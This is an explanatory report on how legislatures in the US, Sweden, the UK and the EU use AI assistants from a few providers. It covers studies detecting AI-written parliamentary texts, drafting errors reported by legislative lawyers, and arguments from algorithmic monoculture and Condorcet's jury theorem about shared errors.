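# Legislators Who Rely on AI Assistants from One Provider

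## How legislators use AI assistants, and what they share

A legislator's office produces a great deal of text, including bills and amendments, floor speeches, questions for witnesses and ministers, press releases, briefing notes, and letters to constituents. Legislators write little of it themselves. In the US Congress, staffers have ghostwritten speeches for almost as long as it has existed. Professional drafters turn policy ideas into legal language, and party offices, committees and lobbyists supply much of the rest. In smaller legislatures, though, a member may have to write nearly all of it alone.

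Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislative offices have done a growing share of their writing with AI assistants, software that a person instructs in ordinary language. Many offices in one chamber often use the same assistant, or different assistants that run on the same underlying system. Parties have always handed out talking points, but the writing was still spread over hundreds of offices and thousands of people. If one company's software helps write most of the drafts, that could change how legislators argue, how wide a range of views they hear from one another, and how far they can answer for what goes out under their names.

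A *model* is the trained system that produces text. An *assistant* is the product a person types into, such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The *provider* is the company that trains the model or runs the assistant. Sometimes these are two companies. Microsoft, for example, runs Copilot, while OpenAI and Anthropic train most of the models behind it. An assistant and its models can also share a name, as with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

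A provider first trains a model to predict an enormous body of text. It then shapes the model's manner, refusals and judgments in a stage called *post-training*, largely by rewarding some answers over others. Whoever runs the assistant adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. So when a staffer asks for the best arguments against a fishing quota, the answer depends on the training and the system prompt as well as the request, which is the only one of the three the staffer controls.

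### Adoption in 2026

The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot in 2024. In September 2025 it reversed course and announced up to 6,000 one-year licences for a version of Copilot that has stronger legal and data protections and can connect to a user's email and files, as Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* reported. Offices could sign up from January 2026. By August about half the licences were in use and House officials had extended the deal, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which draws on internal policies and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers.

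Half of 6,000 is well short of the whole House. The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) puts the number of daily users on the House network at between 15,000 and 19,000. It also reports that the House released a "secure AI chatbot" to all its staff in June 2026, but does not name the product or the model that runs it. A month later, the Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026) announced plans for My Intelligent Assistant, or Mia, an agent that would connect to data sources throughout the House. That announcement does not name the model either, so people outside the House cannot learn from these documents which company's model serves the whole staff.

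House offices may also buy their own assistants. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, said in an interview with Tews (2026), *Can Congress Use AI?*, that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are approved in the House alongside Copilot. Wilson said some offices have adopted the tools eagerly and some members have banned them. In March 2026, Wilson (2026) testified that staff at every training session reported feeling behind and unsure what the rules permit.

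Spending records give a rough idea of which AI tools House offices choose for themselves. POPVOX, a civic-technology company, searched House disbursements from January 2025 to March 2026 for the names of AI vendors and found about $157,000 in spending. ChatGPT accounted for 72% of it, Claude for under 9%, and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, for a single payment of $300. Most of the rest went to transcription and media-editing software. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was three and a half times what it was a year earlier. Copilot does not appear in the records, probably because the House buys it centrally. The sums are small and exclude use through free or personal accounts, so they are better evidence of which tools offices prefer than of how much they use them.

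The Senate acted later. In March 2026 the chief information officer under its Sergeant at Arms, the office that runs the chamber's administration, approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for work with Senate data. Every Senate employee got free access to Copilot Chat and one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo, printed in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, suggests using Copilot for drafting, editing, summaries, research and "preparing talking points and briefing material". FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* explained that the Senate had allowed earlier versions of these tools since 2023, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. The new approvals, which did not include Claude, were the first to cover official Senate data under a policy from October 2025. In September, McDaniel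 (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices had chatbots but no authorization for the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate.

The Washington Post collected examples of AI use in Congress, ranging from trivial tasks to ones central to legislative work. One press secretary has Claude find local reporters' contact details but refuses to let it write anything in the member's name. A Republican aide writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, and the subcommittee he works for has used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help generate questions for them. A Democratic office has been exploring how to give the software the member's past statements so that it can write in his voice. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. These are anecdotes from people willing to talk to a reporter,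 and nobody has published a count of how common each use is.

State legislators often have much less help. Members of the South Dakota Senate have no full-time staff, and one of them, Amber Hulse, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, constituent email, speeches and legislation. For a member in that position, the assistant does work that staff would otherwise do. Hulse also said that she can now hear when a colleague's floor speech was written by AI.

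Evidence from outside the United States is patchier. According to Northeastern University, India, Italy and Brazil use AI to transcribe and translate parliamentary proceedings and to search legislative records, which is clerical work that doesn't involve writing what members say. The European Parliament has its own platform, which offers several models. The best evidence of members and governments using AI for drafting comes from the texts they produced in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

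### Traces in parliamentary texts

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate how much parliamentary writing comes from chatbots. The team, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Edinburgh Napier University in Scotland, needed texts that were certainly human and texts that were certainly not to train a detector. For the human texts, they took 1,400 Swedish and 1,400 British ones from before about 2021, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write them. For the machine texts, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarize each human text, then had a model write a full text from the summary alone in a fresh session. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest. The procedure mimics how a politician might type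 in a few key points and ask for a draft.

The classifier is simple enough to check by hand. It gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words. The starting weight is (*m* − *h*) / (*m* + *h*), where *m* is the number of times the word appears in machine texts and *h* the number of times it appears in human ones, so starting weights range from −1 for a word that only humans used to +1 for a word that only machines used. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To judge a text, the program adds up the weights of everything in it, plus a constant, and labels the text as machine-written if the total is zero or more. "United Kingdom" raises the total, and "UK" lowers it. No single word decides the label. One machine-written passage scored 13.6, and still scored 2.9 after the researchers replaced half a dozen telltale words.

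The classifier was right about 95% of single English paragraphs and 97% of single Swedish paragraphs that it had not seen before. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of human paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. It did far better on whole texts, which give it more evidence. It wrongly flagged only one UK text from 2021 and one Swedish text from the 2021–22 session.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts, up to April 2026. Their stricter count included only texts that the classifier flagged as a whole. Their looser count included any text with at least one flagged paragraph, but to limit false alarms they excluded paragraphs on which the classifier was not confident.

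| UK, year | Whole text | Any paragraph | Sweden, session | Whole text | Any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

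The team also searched the texts for words such as "chatbot", "Copilot" and "Claude" and read every hit. They found no text in which the author disclosed using AI.

The Swedish result looks solid. The whole-text rate for motions, which are proposals from members of parliament, rose from almost zero to about one in fifteen. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, puts the looser count at around 300 motions in the latest session and reports no significant difference between parties. The researchers excluded motions under 2,000 characters, which were more than half of the recent ones, so the rates apply only to longer motions.

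The paper and the press release call the British texts "motions", but the paper's data section describes written statements from Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament. Ministers normally make these statements to put government business on record, and officials in their departments typically do much of the drafting. One of the paper's examples fits this pattern, reporting that the government met all its objectives at an international whaling meeting. So the British result mostly measures how Whitehall writes. It doesn't show what backbench or opposition MPs do, and their independence of mind matters most if the worry is that a chamber will start to sound alike.

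The British numbers are also less reliable than they look. The classifier flagged a paragraph in 2.35% of statements in 2021 and 3.51% in 2022, and nearly all of those are false alarms, because ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. False alarms were apparently already rising for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because the subject matter of government had changed. The increase by 2026 is still real, but smaller than the 15% figure suggests. The jump in whole texts probably reflects fewer than ten documents, since ministers issue about 800 statements a year and the 2.12% covers only four months.

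Other errors push the estimates in both directions. The researchers trained the detector on the output of 2026-era models, so it may miss text from the clumsier chatbots of 2023, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. On the other hand, a writer who heavily edits an AI draft can score below the detection threshold. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the passage that scored 13.6 sound more human, the new version scored about −0.3, although it was also much shorter. The detector also cannot identify a member who asks an assistant for arguments and then writes the speech by hand, a use that may matter most for debate.

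### Four degrees of sharing

Two legislators who "use the same AI" may have quite different things in common.

Legislators who share one product may not be using the same model. Everyone with a House Copilot licence gets the same interface and the same built-in rules, such as its refusal to write attacks on parties or politicians, but the models underneath keep changing. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* traces the recent history. Claude models first joined OpenAI's in Copilot in September 2025, and in May 2026 Claude became the default in Excel and PowerPoint. In July Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model across Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Copilot's chat. By September users could choose between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol or let Copilot pick for them (Quickenden, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, 2026). That month Microsoft also added Grok for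 customers in an early-access programme, switched off unless an administrator turns it on (Shintaku, *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*, 2026). On 20 November it added GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra (Microsoft, *Available today*, 2026).

Two staffers in the same office could therefore ask Copilot the same question and get answers from different companies' models, and they might not notice. When the default model changes, however, everyone who hasn't changed their settings moves to the new one at the same time. Which model answers can also depend on location, because Microsoft leaves Claude on by default for most commercial customers but off by default in the EU and the UK.

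Legislators may also share one model under several brands. ChatGPT and Copilot both use OpenAI's models, so a staffer who distrusts Copilot's answer and asks ChatGPT for a second opinion may be consulting the same model under a different system prompt. According to the memo, the Senate's Copilot Chat runs in Microsoft's government cloud, a separate version of the service for public bodies. Claude was not available there when the Senate approved Copilot Chat in March. Shintaku (2026) reported that Claude would reach government customers from August, but only if their administrators opted in, and only for users with the premium licence, which excludes basic Copilot Chat. The three assistants on the Senate's list therefore very probably used models from only two companies, OpenAI and Google. House offices can buy Claude separately, but it is unclear whether administrators there have enabled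 it within Copilot.

Legislators may instead use different models from the same provider. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic sells Opus, Sonnet and other models. Each company's models differ in capability and price, but the same company decides how all of them should handle a question about abortion or immigration, and those decisions very likely carry over from one model to the next.

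The loosest kind of sharing is between different models trained in similar ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete, but they train their models on much of the same public text and use similar post-training methods. If a chamber's members were split evenly among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they could easily hear only somewhat more varied arguments than if they all used one of them, though this is an empirical question.

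Nobody can yet tell from what legislatures publish how far legislators use the same AI models, because no study has identified which model wrote a parliamentary text. The classifier of Suvanto and colleagues only distinguishes human from machine text. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector over about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources, none of them a legislature. The share of text flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to about 5% in the American sources and about 7% in the Chinese sources in 2026. They name the reliable identification of particular models as the most important improvement still to come. The existing evidence on sharing comes from purchases, approvals and interviews, which show what legislators can use but little about which model produced a given speech or clause.

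Legislators' offices sometimes reveal their use of AI by accident. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose first line ended in a time-stamp and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had pasted in the chatbot's entire answer. Luna was unbothered. She told the Washington Post that her staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that she likes Grok better but her staffer prefers Claude.

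## The case for giving every office an assistant, and its record so far

People who want an AI assistant in every legislative office usually begin by pointing out how few people work in each one. Tech Policy Press' *Bots in Congress* noted that the US House has had 435 voting members since 1913, while the population has tripled. Congress has also kept its own budget tight since the mid-1990s, when cutting it became politically advantageous. Noveck (2025), who studies technology in government at Northeastern University, told the House modernization subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year.

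The agencies that Congress oversees are far larger than Congress itself. The Committee on House Administration (2024) wrote that AI could put a lean Congress on more equal terms with them. People inside the House gave The Washington Post a similar reason for moving fast. They said the Trump administration is pushing AI throughout the government, and Congress can't oversee it properly if it falls behind. The Supreme Court added to Congress's work in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which leaves Congress to settle more of the details itself. Speaking for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, Rackey argued in *Written Testimony of John D. Rackey, Ph.D* (2026) that Congress lacks the experts and staff to do that.

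Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* described how lobbyists already suggest paragraphs for bills and carve out exceptions for their clients. A legislator with no staff may have nowhere else to get a free draft. An AI assistant offers a second one from a source that has no client to serve, at least when the bill isn't about AI companies.

Wilson, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, made the case to House appropriators in March 2026. Executive agencies have innovation offices and money to try out AI. Most of the bodies that support Congress have neither, and Wilson feared that Congress would fall behind and never catch up. Wilson proposed spending $2.15 million: $1 million for a six-person office to train House staff, $650,000 for trials at eight support bodies, and $500,000 to speed up the security reviews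 that new software must pass. Those reviews can take more than a year, and some applicants never get a formal answer.

The argument is most persuasive when a legislator has no help. Amber Hulse of the South Dakota Senate has no full-time staff, while a senior member of Congress can call a committee lawyer. In Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws*, another state legislator described using AI for research, early drafts and comparisons with other states' laws, which is roughly the job of a legislative assistant. Small teams in Congress also report gains. Sydney Broome, 22, her office's only press secretary, told the Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week. In *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Steil praised Representative Keith Self's staff for building a tool that summarizes new bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory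 impact statement for less than a dollar a run.

These are users' own estimates and a politician's praise. Nobody seems to have measured whether assistants narrow the gap between weak offices and strong ones. They could also open a new gap between offices that use them freely and offices that don't. A Republican press secretary whose office restricts AI complained to the Post that other offices had an unfair advantage, and that hers could publish far more op-eds if it were less wary of it. Giving every office the same assistant would address her complaint, but it would also lead to many more op-eds.

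A deeper problem for the capacity argument is that executive agencies and lobbyists can buy the same software. Clocker (2024), an official in the House's administrative office, warned that advocacy groups were already building language models to engage Congress, and that widespread use would increase the House's workload. On this view, Congress needs assistants partly to handle what others send it using theirs. But a lobbying firm with forty researchers gains less from an assistant than a senator with none does. So the capacity argument still holds, but more for the poorest offices than for Congress as a whole.

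The alternative is to hire people. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the in-house technology think tank that it abolished in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. Rackey asked for more money so that committees could hire lawyers and subject experts. Hiring people costs more. The House's bill-drafting office requested $18.4 million for 2026 and spends 93% of its money on a staff of about a hundred, so Wilson's whole package would pay for roughly a dozen more staff there. Congress could do both, but the two requests go to the same subcommittee.

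### Keeping the files in the building

The advocates' most practical argument is that staff already use AI, whatever their employer provides. One Republican aide told the Post that he had exported all his phone contacts and years of text messages into a personal Claude account and used it to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) profiled a Democratic communications director who used a private Gemini subscription while the House moved slowly on AI, and built a bot that follows floor action. House rules forbid staff to give a chatbot constituents' personal information, but most of the staffers who spoke to the Post didn't know the rules.

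When the institution buys the assistant, it can keep such material under a contract it has negotiated and on systems it can inspect. House officials chose Copilot partly for this reason, since the House already used Microsoft software and could keep its work inside one system. The House has also opened a secure test environment where staff can build their own tools with help from its technical experts, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026).

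This is a good argument for institutional purchase, but not for a single provider. The European Parliament's platform, EPGenAI Hub, gives official access to models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Wilson wants each support body to compare at least two platforms so that none commits to a vendor too early. Wilson also urged Congress not to commission custom models, because they would be out of date before anyone could use them. Chambers move towards one provider mostly because it is convenient. The House already had Microsoft's software, and since February 2026 Microsoft has also delivered the House's Copilot training.

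### Common ground

Some advocates hope that AI can help people both write and reach agreement. The best-known evidence is a Google DeepMind experiment in which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that fair discussion could lead people to agreement.

Small groups of people in Britain, usually about five per group, considered a political question. Each person privately wrote an opinion. One model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Members then criticized it, the system revised it in response, and the members judged the result.

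Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points during the exercise. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms while still following the majority. The team got similar results from an online citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

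A 56% preference is a modest win, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system didn't check facts, and group members never talked to each other. Unlike legislators, they also didn't answer to voters or a party whip. Two legislators may disagree about a farm subsidy because they represent different farmers, even if they understand each other well.

Later projects have mostly gathered the views of the public. In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents to propose ideas for the area's future and vote on one another's. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped sort their roughly 4,000 ideas and find where participants agreed. Noveck suggested that Congress start similarly, with platforms where constituents could comment on pending bills and committees could collect evidence. No trial of an AI mediator among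 sitting legislators seems to have been published.

Even a successful trial would provide little evidence about Copilot, because the Habermas Machine mediated between people who disagreed. It was given all their opinions and was meant to treat each fairly, whereas an assistant in a legislator's office is given one side's views and works for that side. A chamber could buy ten thousand Copilot licences without getting any of the benefits of mediation.

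### Repairing drafts in the House

In August 2026 Politico reported that AI drafts were taking up more time at the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. It had interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. One person who had advised the office on AI said that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*). This counts against the argument that assistants add capacity, since a decent first draft should save the lawyers time. Four congressional staffers told Politico that using AI for drafting was becoming routine.

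The mistakes are small but can change what a law does. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI misses whether money should be provided as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A credit comes straight off a person's tax bill, while a deduction reduces taxable income and is therefore worth more to people in higher brackets, so a draft that uses the wrong one sends the money to different people. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, citing Politico's story, reported that some drafts defined "state" as only the fifty states, which would shut the District of Columbia and tribal nations out of a federal programme, and that some cited existing laws incorrectly.

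The claim about repair time is plausible, but it comes from an anonymous adviser, and nobody has published timings. The problem may not be specific to AI. Warren Burke, who heads the office, testified in March 2026 that text from outside often takes longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

Burke's workload figures have circulated alongside the story about AI, and most of them describe something older. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, gave the longer run:

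| Congress | Bills introduced in the House | Attorneys in the office | Their average experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114th (2015–16) | 6,536 | – | – |
| 115th (2017–18) | 7,401 | 47 | 15.5 years |
| 116th (2019–20) | 9,067 | 53 | 12.8 years |
| 117th (2021–22) | 9,709 | 59 | 12.3 years |
| 118th (2023–24) | 10,564 | 68 | 11.4 years |

About four-fifths of the increase in bills and of the fall in attorneys' experience came before ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of the 117th Congress. The office hired fast enough to keep the number of bills per attorney roughly level, but beginners replaced veterans, and the lawyers who know a subject best also have to train the newcomers in it. By the time of Burke's testimony in March 2026, the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of whom had served less than ten years.

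In the 118th Congress the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. Staff could already use chatbots in those years, but the House had not yet bought Copilot. Burke's 2025 statement reports a 72% jump in drafting requests, its most alarming number, but this covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that opened in January 2025, which were also before the purchase.

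That jump did not last. Burke testified in 2026 that the office had received 23,239 requests over thirteen months, against 21,979 in the previous Congress, a rise of 5.7%. If both counts run from opening day, the office received about 1,100 fewer requests after the first 60 days than it had two years earlier. BPC Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, wrote that requests had "skyrocketed", which is fair over a decade but wrong over the period when AI drafting took off. Burke spoke of "bracing for AI" to add to the workload, which suggests that most of the increase had not yet arrived.

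The number of drafts may have risen since the thirteen months ended in early 2026, just as offices began signing up for Copilot. Politico's interviews came half a year later. The evidence so far suggests that AI has made some drafts worse to work with, but doesn't show that it has led to many more drafts reaching the office.

One of the office's reforms could let bad drafts through more easily. By April 2025 it had created a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. This was a sensible way to save lawyers' time when most outside text came from people who knew some law. Now a staffer can generate a bill in a minute and have the office put it into official format without a lawyer checking what it would do.

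### More amendments in Brussels

About 2,100 people at the European Parliament, roughly a fifth of its staff, use AI every day, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Politico. In July, several committee chairs complained that members and their assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. The number of amendments needing translation had surged, many had a recognizable style, and occasionally one cited a law that does not exist.

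The chairs were giving their impressions, and they offered no count of the extra amendments or estimate of AI's share of them. A recognizable style is weak evidence that AI wrote a particular text, because human parliamentary assistants also copy each other, but a citation of a nonexistent law is much stronger evidence. Extra amendments add to the translators' work whoever wrote them, because the Parliament works in 24 official languages and each amendment takes time to translate regardless of its quality.

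The Parliament had been more supportive of AI in January, when its Legal Affairs Committee broadly supported a report calling for AI tools to make EU legislation more professional, according to Europe.Table's *EU legislation* (2026). By November the administration was preparing new recommendations because of the rise in AI-assisted amendments, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, accepted that AI can help draft amendments but warned members against using it as a substitute for the legislative process, according to Kitson's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (2026).

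EPGenAI Hub is meant to stop members from pasting draft laws into public chatbots, and it may do that well. But it will not reduce the number of amendments, and could easily increase it, because everyone may use an official tool without embarrassment.

### Faults that better models may cure

Invented laws and wrong citations are probably temporary problems, because a program can check whether a law exists and whether it has a section 12. The House's drafting lawyers and the Clerk's office already have the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a proposal would change current law. When it can't determine where a change belongs, it returns an error, so the user knows something is wrong. A chatbot may instead present a guess as fact. Adding such checks to an assistant is ordinary engineering, and a checklist can catch errors like a definition of "state" that leaves out the District of Columbia.

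The most discouraging test of AI on legislative work comes from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, which has thousands of bills waiting for summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House hearing in June 2026 that the service had tried six models over two years on about 1,000 bills, and that fewer than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that members were "stunned".

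The figure is less damning than it sounds because it pools six models over two years. Models improved enormously in that time, so it can't show how the latest would do. Wilson had already told appropriators that the service was holding AI to a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", which no system can meet, while the backlog of bills grew. The service does have a reason for caution, though. Hundreds of offices read the same official summary, so an error in it misleads all of them, whereas an error from an office's own one-dollar summarizer mostly affects that office.

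The service wants $1.6 million a year for data scientists and a confidential model that it might train on legislative data. The Library of Congress, its parent, has asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform, and its acting head warned that without one Congress "will be left behind", according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Wilson called funding a larger platform a waste of money unless expectations became more realistic and staff got help in using it. Staff training also matters for the drafting errors, because a staffer who knows that a "grant" differs from a "credit" can tell the assistant which one the member wants.

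### What would remain if every draft were perfect

Suppose the assistants stop making mistakes. Members would still have to read what they produce.

The annual defence bill for 2025 shows how heavy the load already was. The House committee approved a text of 1,008 pages by 57 votes to 1, and members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, of which the House adopted 338. Reading them all at one minute each would take 23 hours. Committees cannot handle many more. For decades they have held fewer hearings and called fewer witnesses, according to Rackey, while members' scheduling conflicts have become severe and committee funding has stagnated.

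An assistant lets an office write an amendment with almost no effort, but each one makes more work for translators in Brussels, drafting lawyers in Washington and the colleagues who have to decide how to vote. Each member gains by filing more, even if all of them would prefer a chamber where everybody filed less. Better drafts would probably make this worse, because a committee can quickly reject an amendment that cites a nonexistent law but should give a competent one a proper response.

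Some of the flood of paperwork is a benefit that supporters of assistants promised. When a member with no staff can put forward a properly drafted amendment, the legislature hears from a district it used to ignore. A committee chair may reasonably see the extra paperwork as a nuisance, while that member may reasonably see it as a success.

Chambers have ways to cope, but each has a drawback. In the House, the Rules Committee usually decides which amendments reach the floor, so the more amendments members submit, the more of the real decision the committee makes. Members can also have an assistant summarize the amendments, as Self's office does with new bills. But then machines would be summarizing what other machines wrote, and a member would learn only what the summary included about a colleague's proposal.

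Even perfect drafts wouldn't teach staff what they used to learn by writing. Politico's sources said that staff who draft with AI aren't forced to "learn the issue as deeply". According to Burke's 2025 statement, Burke's office teaches House staff how to understand and explain legislation, mainly by drafting with them. Its lawyers already had too little time for this in 2025, and an assistant that turns a vague idea into finished text removes the need to draft together.

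TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) traced the same loss in tax law back to well before AI. For much of the postwar period, the House's chief tax drafter was the lawyer Ward Hussey. Members would agree on a policy in outline, and Hussey would question their staff about its consequences and alternatives before writing the text. That process began to break down in the mid-1990s, when the Ways and Means Committee started demanding legislative language before it would consider a proposal.

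Many of Hussey's questions had no correct answer. Choosing between a tax credit and a deduction for families means choosing which families to help, and an elected official should make that choice. An assistant that goes straight from the idea to flawless text makes the choice itself, perhaps without the member ever learning that there was one. TaxProf Blog expresses hope that staff could work out policy with AI as a partner over repeated rounds, and so recover some of what Hussey's drafting room provided. An assistant could certainly ask Hussey's questions, but that would help only if a staffer with forty amendments to file by Friday were willing to answer them.

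## The case against: shared errors, dependence and delegation

Better software or stricter filing rules might fix invented laws and piles of amendments, but critics of a common assistant also have objections that would stand even if it wrote flawlessly and nobody abused it. Members who consult the same source may make the same mistakes. A legislature that relies on one company's product gives that company power over it, even if the company never uses that power. And voters elected a person to think about their problems, who may have no right to delegate that thinking. These arguments come from mathematics and political philosophy, and little of the evidence on them comes from legislators.

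### The same adviser in every office

Farmers who plant a single variety of a crop can lose all of it to a single disease. By analogy, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They showed that this can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. The firms take turns, in random order, to hire the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some errors, or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. If both use the vendor's, the second firm gets the next name on the same list. Had it ranked the candidates independently, it might have spotted a good one whom the vendor had placed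 too low. They proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of vendor accuracy at which each firm does better to use the vendor's ranking, whatever the other firm does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had used it.

The loss disappears if the vendor's list is good enough, since a perfect list would produce the best possible hires. It may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the damage in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Legislators do something comparable to competing for candidates when they search a bill for flaws. An opposition that uses the same assistant as the government may mostly find flaws the government has already found.

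Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that share only some parts, such as training data, and examined who is harmed. Their measure is how often every system fails the same person, divided by how often that would happen if the failures were unrelated. Suppose the offices of a bill's sponsor and its chief critic each overlook one flaw in five. If their oversights are unrelated, both miss one flaw in 25. If they always overlook the same flaws, both miss one in five, so the measure is 5.

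In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made failures coincide. To the researchers' surprise, sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Failures coincided more when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained a thin layer on top than when they retrained the model itself. The experiments used small models doing simple classification, which is very different from a chatbot writing a speech, but the result counts against assuming that a shared model always leads to shared failures.

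In a legislature, the people harmed would be those whose situation every office's assistant overlooks. A draft that omits the District of Columbia from its definition of "state" is a small problem if one office files it, but a bigger one if the offices that should have caught the omission asked the same assistant to check.

### Better members, worse majority

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out why a group can be wiser than its members. Suppose a vote has a correct answer, each member is more likely than not to choose it, and the members are independent, so that one being right makes it no more likely that another is. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and the majority of a bigger group is even more likely to be right, because individual mistakes get outvoted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021)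 compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, most will almost certainly land on the true side.

In a chamber of 101 members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time if the members' judgments are independent.

Now 20 of them follow the advice of an assistant that is right 80% of the time. The chamber is almost always right when the assistant is. When the assistant is wrong, all 20 vote the wrong way, and the chamber needs 51 correct votes from the other 81 members, who supply about 49 on average and reach 51 only about a third of the time. The chamber is therefore right about 87% of the time, counting nearly all of the 80% of cases where the assistant is right and a third of the other 20%. Once 40 members follow the assistant, the rest have practically no chance of outvoting them when it is wrong, so the chamber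 is right only as often as the assistant.

| Members who follow the assistant | Average member is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 40 | 68% | 80% |
| All 101 | 80% | 80% |

Each member who follows the assistant votes correctly more often than before, but the chamber as a whole makes worse decisions. The members face the same problem as the two firms, because a member who gives up the assistant for the chamber's sake will be wrong twice as often.

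A chamber can tolerate some copying. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) uses a standard model in which each voter copies an outside "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Let Δ*p* be the probability that an average member, voting independently, chooses the right option, minus the probability of choosing a wrong one. As long as the probability of copying stays below Δ*p* / (1 + Δ*p*), a large enough body will almost always be right, even if the leader is wrong. In the example, Δ*p* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the limit is one-sixth, or about 17 members out of 101. If members were right 75% of the time, the limit would be one-third.

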